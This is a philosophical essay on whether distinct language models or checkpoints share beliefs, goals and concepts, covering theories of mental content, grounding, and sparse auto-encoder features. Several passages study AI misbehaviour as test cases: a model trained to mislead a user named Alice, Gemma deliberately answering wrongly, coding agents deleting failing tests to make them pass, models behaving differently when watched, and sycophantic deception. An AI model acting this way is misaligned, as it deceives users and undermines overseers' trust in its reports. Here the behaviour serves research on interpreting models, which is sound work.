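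Attributing beliefs from behaviour extends easily to many models because it doesn't require examining their weights. If Claude and ChatGPT both reliably answer questions about Spain correctly, we have evidence that both believe Madrid is its capital. These answers are much weaker evidence about goals. A correct answer is evidence that the model had the goal of answering that question, but not that it will have any particular goal in its next conversation. To support a claim such as "models want to avoid shutdown", researchers need to find a pattern across many situations.

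### Whether models have stable dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires. Some of their evidence comes from experiments that Mei and colleagues published in 2024 on older versions of ChatGPT. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a way to split some money, and neither player gets anything if the other, the responder, rejects it. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer, while ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same. After playing the proposer, ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder.

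Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can plan around other players. But the two versions, both from the same company, reacted differently to the same experience, so an interpretation that predicted one version's offers could have failed to predict the other's.

Coding agents offer stronger evidence of goals, since they divide a task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still see complications, because users set the agents' goals and many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. Pretraining, fine-tuning, system prompts and users' instructions also shape what an agent does, with no clear ranking among them. The agent's apparent goals may therefore be a patchwork of separate dispositions.

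They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If slightly rewording a question changes what a model does, there may be no single goal that its actions promote. One possible reply is that each session is a different agent. A session that starts with a request to play chess would want to win, while one that starts with a request for a poem would have no interest in chess. On this view, "models want to win at chess" can only be a claim about sessions with certain kinds of prompts.

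Another possible reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, causes the varied behaviour, and that the model sometimes pursues it by saying things it doesn't believe. This would support much broader claims, but it is hard to test because almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. Researchers would have to specify beforehand what the model expects each user to like, then look for cases in which it does something else.

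### When a model may be playing a part

Smith and colleagues show how role-play can mislead someone inferring a model's beliefs from its behaviour. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and calm expression, as a novelist might. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real. When they told models to stop playing such roles and asked who they were, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini.

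When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was normally very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim that it was Qwen, although convincing evidence could do so. Asking it only to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt seems to have changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, and that Gemini wasn't just following instructions. This conclusion isn't certain, since a model that follows instructions closely might also treat "You are Qwen" and "Pretend you are Qwen" differently.

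Models may also understand the same prompt differently. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter various prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts that real developers had written. Two models with the same goals may act differently if one thinks a scenario is real and the other thinks it is a test. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking about plausibility could itself have made the models suspicious.

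In another case, a user told Gemma that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help create a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A researcher who recorded only the letters might conclude that Gemma was trying to deceive the user. The explanation makes this less likely, though Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have wanted to deceive the user but failed to hide what it had done.

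### Varying the context before looking inside

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should study a model's behaviour in many contexts before interpreting its mechanisms. One reason is that a model might accept a claim without believing it, as a lawyer may when treating a client as innocent in court. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. They doubt that probes, which read properties such as truth from a model's activations, can currently distinguish belief from acceptance.

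One proposal is to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. Suppose two coding agents both proceed as if a backup exists. A researcher could make a mistake more harmful without changing the evidence, and see whether either agent stops relying on the backup. The trade-off between belief and desire complicates this test, because an agent that is 95 per cent confident a backup exists might still check for one if losing the files would be serious enough. The researcher would need to observe other choices, such as one between two tests, to find out whether the agent's confidence had changed or only its caution.

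Friedman and Duede identify four ways to vary a model's context: changing its weights or fixed instructions, its prompt, the tools it can use, or how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Comparing checkpoints varies the weights. To test whether two checkpoints share a goal, a researcher could keep the other conditions the same for both, then change those conditions one at a time and see whether the checkpoints still behave alike.

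Studying behaviour can show AI researchers which mechanisms to look for, as it did in research on weakly electric fish. Scientists first studied how the fish responded to electrical signals that covered the whole body. They had to watch the fish catch prey to learn that prey produce narrower signals, and this led them to discover a mechanism for filtering signals. But AI models may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them, so even a wide range of tests could mislead researchers.

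### What a shared attitude has to predict

An interpretation supports a claim across models if it predicts what each model will do in new cases better than a description that mentions no beliefs or goals. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that favours the second, simpler explanation.

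One example is a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The rule "give Alice wrong answers" predicts this behaviour just as well as the claim that the model wants to mislead her. To distinguish between these explanations, Alice could tell the model that she will do the opposite of whatever it recommends. If it wants to mislead her and believes what she says, it should now recommend the right action, whereas if it only follows the rule, it will still recommend the wrong one.

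The same method works for comparing models. Suppose two coding agents usually respond to a failed test by editing the function named in the error message. A researcher could give both agents a message that names the wrong function, along with enough evidence to find the real fault. If both repair the real fault, the claim that they want the tests to pass has predicted their behaviour better than the rule that they edit whichever function the message names. The researcher could then let both agents delete a failing test. An agent that wants the tests to pass by any means may delete it, while one that wants the program to work should not.

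Another description that doesn't mention beliefs or goals is "Model B will do whatever Model A did". It may be very accurate for tasks that A has already done, but it predicts nothing about tasks that are new to both models. Those tasks are the best test of whether attributing beliefs and goals adds anything.

Both models should have the same information and tools in each test, and the researcher should check whether they take the scenario to be real. The wording, stakes and tools should vary across tests, so that the models' agreement doesn't depend on one kind of prompt. If an interpretation fits Model A's behaviour but not Model B's, the models may still have the same goal but different beliefs about the situation. A researcher can test this by correcting B's belief. If B still acts differently once it has the same relevant beliefs as A, that is evidence that they don't share the goal.

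## What atomist and molecularist theories of content would require

Representationalists hold that to have a belief is to have an internal state with the right content and causal role. Unlike interpretationists, they can't ascribe the same belief to two models without finding a matching state inside them. They therefore need a theory of what gives an internal state its content.

If atomism is true, models with different beliefs can easily share content, because each concept gets its content from its own link to what it is about. As Jacob explains Fodor's version, to have the concept *elm* is to have a brain that has locked onto the property of being an elm, and the concepts *tree*, *leaf* and *beech* add nothing to its content. Two models, or two checkpoints, could therefore both have beliefs about elms even if only one of them believed that elms are trees.

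### What to look for in each model

An atomist comparing two models must show that each has an identifiable internal state, that this state is linked to cats in the way that fixes content, and that it affects what the model does. The atomist doesn't have to compare the models' whole systems of belief. According to Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, a system represents something if one of its states carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

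In the mathematical sense used here, the information that the state R and the thing z carry about each other is I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H(R) measures our uncertainty about R and H(R | z) measures what remains of it once we know z. Suppose half of a model's inputs are about cats. A state that is active for exactly those inputs carries one bit of information about whether an input is about cats, the maximum possible. A state that is active for a random half of the inputs carries none.

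Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, as Yetman's example of a map of Toronto shows. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it, and its owner could use it to soak up spilled milk. It represents the streets because the owner can use the information about them to find the way. Similarly, a state could indicate almost perfectly that a text is about cats but have no effect on what the model writes. Researchers can test for such an effect by altering the state and seeing whether the model's answers about cats change in ways that fit the state's supposed content.

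Researchers comparing two checkpoints can start from the pattern they found in the earlier one, but with two unrelated models they have to find the state separately in each, and only interpretability research can establish whether both contain such a state. Even if both models pass all four tests, Yetman leaves open whether their states represent the world or only features of text, so a theory of content has to settle whether a "cat" state is about cats or about the word.

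### A state that responds to cats and to the word "cat"

The simplest causal theory holds that a state means whatever causes it. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, a state carries information about cats if it is a law that cats cause it. Both face what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in an image model becomes active for 100 photographs of cats and for 20 photographs of foxes in poor light. Cats account for only 83 per cent of its activations, but cats and badly lit foxes together account for all of them. The state therefore seems to mean *cat or badly lit fox*, and if it does, the model makes no mistake about the foxes.

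A similar problem arises even when nobody makes a mistake, because a thought can be caused by something it isn't about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs, not of the question. A theory of content for language models likewise has to explain how a state could mean *cat* when the word "cat" activates it directly and cats affect it only because people write about them.

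Dretske's solution appeals to learning. A learner trains until a state responds to dogs but not to foxes or stuffed dogs. The state then has the function of indicating dogs, and any later response to a fox is an error. Fodor objects that nothing marks when learning ends. A released model has a clearer end to its learning than a child does, since its developer stops changing the weights. But a developer can also resume training from a checkpoint. Whether the checkpoint's response to a fox is an error or part of learning may then depend on whether the developer does so.

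Fodor also points out that a fox would have activated the state if the learner had seen one just before training ended, so the training fits the content *dog or fox* as well as it fits *dog*. Appealing to the teacher's intention that the learner pick out dogs would explain the learner's content by the content of the teacher's intentions. This is a serious fault in a theory of how content arises, but it matters less to someone who only wants to compare models and can take the meaning of human labels for granted. On this approach, two unrelated image models could share the concept *cat* if people had trained both on photographs labelled by the same standard.

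Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, doesn't mention learning. Foxes activate a person's *cat* state only because the person mistakes them for cats, but cats would activate it even if foxes never did. On this theory, a state means *cat* if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that cats activate the state.
2. Anything else that activates the state does so only because cats do, and the reverse isn't true.
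3. This dependence holds now, and isn't just a fact about the past.

The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dog. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food already did, but salivating doesn't mean *food*.

The theory can be applied to AI by considering two links, one from cats to a model's state and one from the word "cat" to that same state. The table shows what would happen to each link if the other were broken.

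| | If cats no longer affected the state | If the word no longer affected the state |
|---|---|---|
| What the content *cat* requires | The word would stop activating it | Cats would still activate it |
| Model that takes only text | The word would still activate it | Cats would stop affecting it |
| Model that takes text and photographs | The word would still activate it | Cats would still activate it, through photographs |

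In the text-only model, cats affect the state only through text, so the link from cats to the state depends on the link from the word "cat" to the state. The theory therefore seems to imply that the state means the word rather than cats. In the model that also takes photographs, neither link depends on the other. Its state then either means neither cats nor the word, or means *cat or the word "cat"*, which is the kind of content Fodor wanted to rule out.

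People have much the same problem, because cats affect their thoughts only through patterns of light, sound and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if dogs always affected someone through a single visual pattern, Fodor's conditions would imply that the person's thought was about the pattern. So the result for text-only models may be a reason to doubt the theory rather than the models. The encyclopedia also reports the objection that electrodes could activate a brain state whether or not dogs do. Researchers can similarly edit any neural network's activations, so a strict reading of the second condition might leave models with no contents.

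If someone repaired the theory, two checkpoints could share the concept *cat* whenever both had the right pattern of dependence, and so could two models whose training had nothing in common. But a researcher would have to test for that pattern separately in each one, because correct answers about cats wouldn't be enough to establish it.

### Names that inherit their reference

According to causal-historical theories, what a word refers to depends on how it came into use. In Kripke's account, parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from one speaker to another. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him.

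Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this idea to text that models generate. A photocopy of a biography page that mentions Shakespeare also refers to the poet, even if the page blew into a faulty copier by accident. A program that copied single words at random from its training text would also produce words that refer, but any whole sentence it produced would be an accident, like one formed by wind in sand. Modern models differ from this program because their output depends on larger patterns in the training text. Their example is a simple program that swaps the names in sentences. It could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody had written it before.

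On this account, models can very easily share reference. Two companies could train models on entirely different books, and both models' uses of "Shakespeare" would refer to the poet as long as both chains led back to him. This would still hold even if one model were wrong about nearly everything he did, or if a later checkpoint lacked many of the beliefs about him that an earlier one had.

However, a photocopier can reproduce text about Shakespeare without having any beliefs about him. Lederman and Mahowald develop this account partly to show how a model without beliefs could still produce meaningful text. So if two models' words refer to the same person, it doesn't follow that the models share a belief about him. An atomist still has to find an internal state in each model that inherits the name's reference and affects what the model does. The account also has trouble with names that a model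 invents for new things, since no chain in the training text leads to them. It helps even less with a concept or goal that emerges in training and has no name.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, adapt Kripke's theory to classifiers, networks that sort cases into categories. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that learns to rate borrowers from cases that people have marked as high or low risk. They suggest that training anchors the program's output to the property of being high risk, much as naming a baby anchors the name to the child. But the disjunction problem returns if the programmer wrongly marks three people, A, B and C, as high risk, because the output might then mean either *high risk* or *high risk or one of A, B and C*.

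Cappelen and Dever also describe cases that resemble successive checkpoints. In one, someone in Oslo emails a duck-recognition program to Austin. In another, someone adjusts the weights of a program that recognises Pacific black ducks, using a description of eider ducks, until it recognises eiders instead. A third program initially detects cancer but keeps adjusting its own categories. It may come to correct its teachers' mistakes, discover a more useful medical category, or drift until it tracks something of no interest. Cappelen and Dever doubt that Kripke's theory alone is enough to determine which of these programs keep their original reference. They find it plausible that many such cases have no answer until people settle on ways of interpreting the programs. If so, there may be no fact yet about whether a heavily retrained model still has beliefs about the same thing.

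### What training selected a state for

Teleosemantics ties a state's content to its function, often the job for which natural selection favoured it. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often and pass the trait on, so the neurons' function is to indicate dogs. If a fox sets them off by mistake, they still mean *dog* rather than *dog or fox*.

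*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes three processes that the philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks can ground representational content: natural selection, contributing to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. Training a model most resembles learning from feedback. Fodor doubted that evolution could select something as fine-grained as a particular neuron's response to dogs. This doubt is weaker for AI because a training algorithm adjusts individual weights.

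On this theory, two unrelated models can have states with the same content if training selected those states for the same job, just as birds and bats separately evolved wings for flight. Two checkpoints of one model share a training history up to the earlier checkpoint, but later training may have given the same state a different job. To compare contents, researchers would therefore need to know what feedback each model received and how the state contributed to success, and a company may not publish enough for them to find out.

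Even full records might not settle the matter. The rabbits' neurons helped them avoid dogs by responding to anything that looked like a dog. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that only real dogs eat rabbits, so dogs explain the neurons' success. Critics answer that the best explanation might mention predators of a certain kind instead of dogs. Training raises a similar problem if one developer rewards answers about cats that match a reliable encyclopedia and another rewards answers that people rate highly. A state could help both models by carrying information about cats, or it could help the second by carrying information about what people believe about cats. The two models' answers might differ only on questions where the raters are wrong.

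*The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026) discusses a more extreme case, a system with the same internal organisation as ours but no history of evolution or successful use, and argues that its states could acquire content once it began to learn from feedback. The AI version would be a network whose random starting weights happened to match a trained model's exactly. The two would behave identically, but on a strictly historical theory only the trained one would have beliefs about cats, so having the same weights isn't always enough for having the same content. Such a match is wildly unlikely, and an ordinary copy of a model is different because it inherits the original's history.

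Teleosemantics, which explains a state's content by its function, still requires the state to have a causal role. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what fixes content in a system that is already organised to use its states, but not how such a system arises. A researcher must therefore show that a model uses its "cat" state before asking what training selected that state for.

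### Whether text can link a model to the world

All these theories require some connection between a model's states and the things they are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that this requirement was a problem for AI systems that only manipulate symbols. Someone who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up each word but will find only more Chinese words, so it seems they could never learn what any of the words refer to.

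Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether language models, which compute with vectors, are in the same position. They distinguish five things called grounding, including links between words and links to sensory representations, and argue that the problem concerns only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

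They reply that models trained on text have causal links to the world because the people who wrote the text do. These links are indirect, but so are most people's links to quarks and ancient cities. They add that a state must also have a suitable history of selection, meaning that training preserved it because the information it carried helped the system succeed. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy can supply this history, since the accuracy of an answer about cats depends on what cats are like.

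More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text may sometimes be enough for grounding. A network that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because tracking them improves its predictions. Adding a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model that takes images might represent only patterns of pixels if its training never selected states for carrying information about anything beyond them.

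The reply faces an objection that Wojciech Kryszak raised in response to a summary of the paper. Engineers also tune the settings of a simple industrial controller so that it works, and it isn't obvious why its states should be less meaningful than a language model's. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller's states have some content, since they deny that content requires a mind or understanding. But then grounding alone wouldn't show that a language model has beliefs.

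If they are right about fine-tuning, atomism doesn't guarantee that two checkpoints share their contents. Atomism implies that a change in a model's other beliefs doesn't by itself change a representation's content, but fine-tuning can also change the link that fixes that content. For example, a base model and the chatbot that a developer makes from it might have almost the same activation pattern for "cat". Training on prediction might have selected the pattern for carrying information about words, and fine-tuning might then have given it the further function of carrying information about cats.

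The contents may not match human concepts, either. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models may divide up the world in unfamiliar ways because their training differs so much from human experience. A state that researchers label *cat* might track any animal that people write about as a pet. Two models could share that content, and researchers could still be wrong about both if they used the label to predict what the models would say about lions.

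### The same content but different actions

Jacob objects that atomism deprives content of the role it should have in explaining behaviour. Fodor treats *water* and *H₂O* as different symbols with the same content, like Pierre's "London" and "Londres". Suppose Oedipus lacks the concept H₂O. He drinks from a mug because he believes it contains water, but he doesn't believe it contains H₂O. Only the symbols can explain why he has one belief and not the other, so Jacob concludes that content plays no part in the explanation.

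Fodor also argued that any psychology of belief and desire has to assume that people generally know the facts about identity that matter to their actions, which would make cases like that of Oedipus aberrations. Jacob replies that someone who doesn't know that two names refer to the same thing lacks a piece of knowledge but may be perfectly rational.

The same thing could happen with AI models. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. Suppose two models read that a patient has taken the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and a nurse asks whether she can now give the patient acetaminophen. If only one model knows they are the same drug, it may say no while the other says yes. On Fodor's theory, both models believe that the patient has taken the maximum dose of that drug, and both may want to keep the patient safe.

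An atomist could respond that psychological laws have exceptions, and that most current models would know that the two names refer to the same drug. Researchers can test how common the exceptions are by asking models the same question with each name. They could instead add the missing knowledge to the generalisation, and predict a refusal only from models that know the names refer to the same drug. This should work better, but the prediction then depends on several beliefs together. So even if the content of each belief is independent of the others, researchers still have to know a good deal about a model's other beliefs to predict what it will do.

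### Sharing a few inferences

Jacob also doubts that atomism works for concepts such as *widow*, *bachelor* and *Tuesday*. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at once, however far away she was. No signal could have travelled that fast, so Jacob denies that becoming a widow was a real change in her that could cause thoughts about widows. People instead infer that she is a widow from their beliefs that Socrates was her husband and that he is dead. Jacob suggests that having such concepts depends on knowing how words are connected in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theories also struggle with words such as "of" and "unless". Many concepts in claims about AI goals, such as *helpful* and *authorised*, seem more like *widow* than like *cat*.

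Molecularism fits these concepts better, because it requires models to share only a few inferences. In the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's best-known example, a thinker has the concept *and* only if they find it compelling to infer a conjunction from its two claims, and each claim from the conjunction. Researchers can test whether two checkpoints, or two unrelated models, make these three inferences in simple cases. A model that sometimes fails with a very long sentence might still have the concept. *Tuesday* might require only the inferences that place it after Monday and before Wednesday.

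Choosing the inferences for *helpful* is much harder. Suppose Model A infers that an answer isn't helpful if it would let the user hurt someone. Model B thinks such an answer would be helpful but wrong to give. If A's inference is part of what "helpful" means, the two models have different goals when each wants to be helpful. If it isn't, they may share a goal and disagree about what achieves it. Quine's attack on the analytic-synthetic distinction leaves molecularists without an obvious way to decide.

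Some philosophers defend a modest version of the analytic-synthetic distinction. Hilary Putnam accepted much of Quine's criticism but held that "All bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic, because the only way to tell whether someone is a bachelor is to check whether he is an unmarried man. Jacob reports an objection, which Fodor credits to Jerry Katz, that checking whether a man is *unwed* might be a second way, unless "unwed" and "unmarried" mean the same thing. So we can't count the ways without already knowing which words are synonymous. Even if Putnam can answer this, his proposal doesn't cover *helpful*, since people judge helpfulness in many ways.

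The philosopher Michael Devitt starts from our purposes in ascribing meanings, which include explaining behaviour and learning about the world from what people say. On his view, the inferences that serve these purposes constitute a word's meaning, even if nobody can identify them just by reflecting on the word. Researchers might look for the inferences that best explain how models use "helpful" across many tasks. They could also train a model to reject one inference and measure how much this disrupts its use of the word. Quine could reply that this measures how central a belief is, and that a central belief need not be true by definition.

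Researchers who only want to predict behaviour can avoid this dispute. They can test on new models and later checkpoints whether models that draw A's inference refuse these requests, and the result doesn't depend on which inferences constitute the meaning of "helpful". But this only tests a claim about how models reason. To say that the models share the goal of being helpful, a molecularist still has to say which inferences count and why B's way of using the word doesn't give it a different goal.

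## Whether different models contain the same features

Atomists and molecularists both need to find an internal state in each model before they can say that two models share a belief. The best-known candidates are features, which are patterns in a network's activations that people can interpret. If separately trained models contained the same features, those features could be the shared concepts that atomists need. But researchers have to train a second network to extract features, and what they find depends partly on how they train it.

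### From activations to features

A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, so single neurons rarely correspond to single concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

For example, the activations of two neurons give a point on a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. But three features can fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. When two features are active together, each reads as only 0.5, and when all three are active, they all read as 0. So this works only if the features are rarely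 active at the same time, which is true of many concepts. Few sentences mention both koalas and mortgages, for example.

A sparse auto-encoder is a network that tries to separate the overlapping features again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations in one layer of the model as it processes one token. The first step turns h into a much longer list, z, which gives the strength of each feature. The function σ ensures that no strength is negative and that most are zero. The second step multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's decoder vector, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Each decoder vector is its feature's direction in the model's activations.

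If it could use every feature at once, the auto-encoder could copy its input without finding any interesting patterns. The standard loss function discourages this:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a number α. Developers usually fix the length of every decoder vector at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the vectors long.

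Suppose an auto-encoder could rebuild an activation from one feature with a strength of 3, leaving an error of 0.5, or from four features whose strengths add up to 6, leaving an error of 0.1. If α is 0.1, the losses are 0.8 and 0.7, so training favours the four features. If α is 0.3, the losses are 1.4 and 1.9, so it favours the single feature. By choosing α, the researcher partly determines which features the auto-encoder finds. Another common design, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features, such as the top 64.

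Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most, and often use another language model to write the label. In an example that Grindrod describes, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's Claude models. When they pushed the model's activations strongly in the feature's direction, the model talked only about the bridge and claimed to be the bridge.

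### Whether features are units of meaning

Features seem to suit atomism well. Each has its own direction, triggers and effects, and an auto-encoder's list of features doesn't include relations between them. Even Grindrod, a holist, acknowledges that the auto-encoder method suggests a form of atomism. Features also suggest that words get their meanings from simpler parts. Perhaps "king" has its meaning because its vector combines *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, rather than because it lies close to "queen" and "prince". In a sentence about a toy lion, the model might remove *ferocious* from "lion" and add *cuddly*.

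One argument for this view is that an auto-encoder can rebuild activations by adding features together, so the features must be the parts of the activations' meaning. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from a common stock of them. But the strips would only be parts of printed shapes, and we would learn nothing from them about what the words mean. Similarly, being able to rebuild activations from features doesn't show that the features are units of meaning.

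Unlike with strips of paper, people can often say what features respond to. Grindrod therefore looks at this too, and finds that many features are not semantic. In the phrase "growing grim" from *Moby Dick*, four features contribute noticeably to a small model's activations for "growing". One responds to forms of the word "grow" and contributes nearly all of the meaning of "growing". Another responds to words ending in "-ing". A random sample of features from Google's Gemma 2 2B includes one for the keyword "namespace" in computer code. Other features track the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is flattering the user.

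The pressure to use few features can also produce strange categories. If an auto-encoder has a feature for the name "Lily", it can describe that name with one fewer feature by learning *women's names other than "Lily"* instead of *women's names*. A larger auto-encoder may move away from basic concepts, replacing *red*, *blue*, *circle* and *square* with *red circle*, *blue square* and so on, so that it can describe each shape with one feature instead of two.

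Grindrod concludes that features are items with their own meanings, alongside words, rather than the parts from which words get their meanings. Features with related meanings also tend to lie close together, so a holist can include both words and features in one network of similarities, "provided that the features are countable". The condition matters because a feature is a direction in a continuous space, and there is always another direction between any two. If every direction were a feature, there would be no gaps between features, and it is hard to see how they could form a network of separate nodes. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*, so the meaningful directions are probably all or mostly separate.

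This answer relies on intuitions about meaning, not on measurements of models. An auto-encoder always produces a finite list of features, but the researcher chooses its length, so that length can't show how many separate features the model has. Published lists range from about 4,000 features to 34 million. Grindrod's argument also leaves atomism open. A *cat* feature might lie close to a *dog* feature because people write about cats and dogs in similar ways, even if its content depends only on its link to cats.

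### Different seeds, different features

Before comparing features across models, we can ask whether two auto-encoders find the same features in one model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two auto-encoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

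Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in the first auto-encoder with one in the second, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once with the decoder vectors and once with the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature becomes active. They counted a feature as shared only if both sets of vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard. When they trained seven more auto-encoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of the nine had no match in any of the other eight. In a larger test on Meta's Llama 3 8B, two auto-encoders with about 131,000 features each, trained from different seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features.

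Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other auto-encoder responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that auto-encoder might have concluded that the model had no feature for the citations.

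Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 auto-encoders on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature from one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 per cent. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and the auto-encoders differed and Gerasimov and colleagues matched only the decoder vectors.

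Their unstable features were also less important. Removing them made little difference to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Labels mentioned parts of words for 39 per cent of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent of stable ones. Extra training reduced the instability, but about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

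Unstable features from different runs tended to occupy the same region of activation space. The runs may have described that region using different directions, just as a map can give positions by distance north and east or by distance north-east and south-east. To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Auto-encoders recovered the other 80 nearly every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

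An atomist could respond to these results by using only stable features, or by treating a whole region as the internal state that carries a content. But stability alone isn't enough, because a method that made the same mistake every time would be perfectly stable. In the same study, auto-encoders with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but their reconstructions were less accurate. Stability is still a useful check, because very few features were stable when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labels for that network's features could score highly anyway, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the model has learned a concept.

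Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that two auto-encoders have found the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared auto-encoders trained on small amounts of data with others trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, an auto-encoder for Gemma 2 2B rebuilt the model's activations almost as well as the full version, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched the full version's. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. As in Grindrod's analogy of the strips of paper, there can be many ways to cut something up and put it back together.

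Some philosophers doubt that there is a single right way to divide a network into features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one level as the true one. They suggest that the best way to divide a network likewise depends on what researchers want to explain or control. If they are right, researchers who claim that two models share a feature also need to say how they divided the models into features.

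### Matching features between models

The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks learn many of the same features. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020, after finding similar curve detectors in several image-recognition networks. Early tests on language models compared individual neurons. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across versions. Superposition could explain this. If each model spreads its features across many neurons in its own way, the neurons could differ even if the features were the same.

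Williams and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "feature". It can mean the vehicle, which is the internal pattern that carries a content, or the content itself, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Two unrelated models can't literally share a direction, because the numbers in their activations have no common order. The universality hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about content, or about the inputs that activate each pattern.

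Researchers can test the claim about inputs by running both models on the same text and recording how active each feature is at each word. They then correlate every feature in one model with every feature in the other, and match those whose activity rises and falls together. If the models split text into different tokens, they must first line up the tokens.

How strongly two features correlate depends on the text used to compare them. Suppose one model has a feature for the office of prime minister and another has a feature for the person who holds it. In a year of newspapers from a country whose leader did not change, the two features could be active in almost exactly the same places. Articles from after a new leader takes office would separate them. Two features can therefore correlate highly on ordinary text and still differ in content in a way that matters in unusual cases.

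Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that identified corresponding auto-encoder features in language models with different architectures. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Lan and colleagues that the spaces occupied by features are similar across different language models. These spaces could be similar even if many individual features had no match. Similarly, unstable features within GPT-2 differed from run to run but stayed in the same region.

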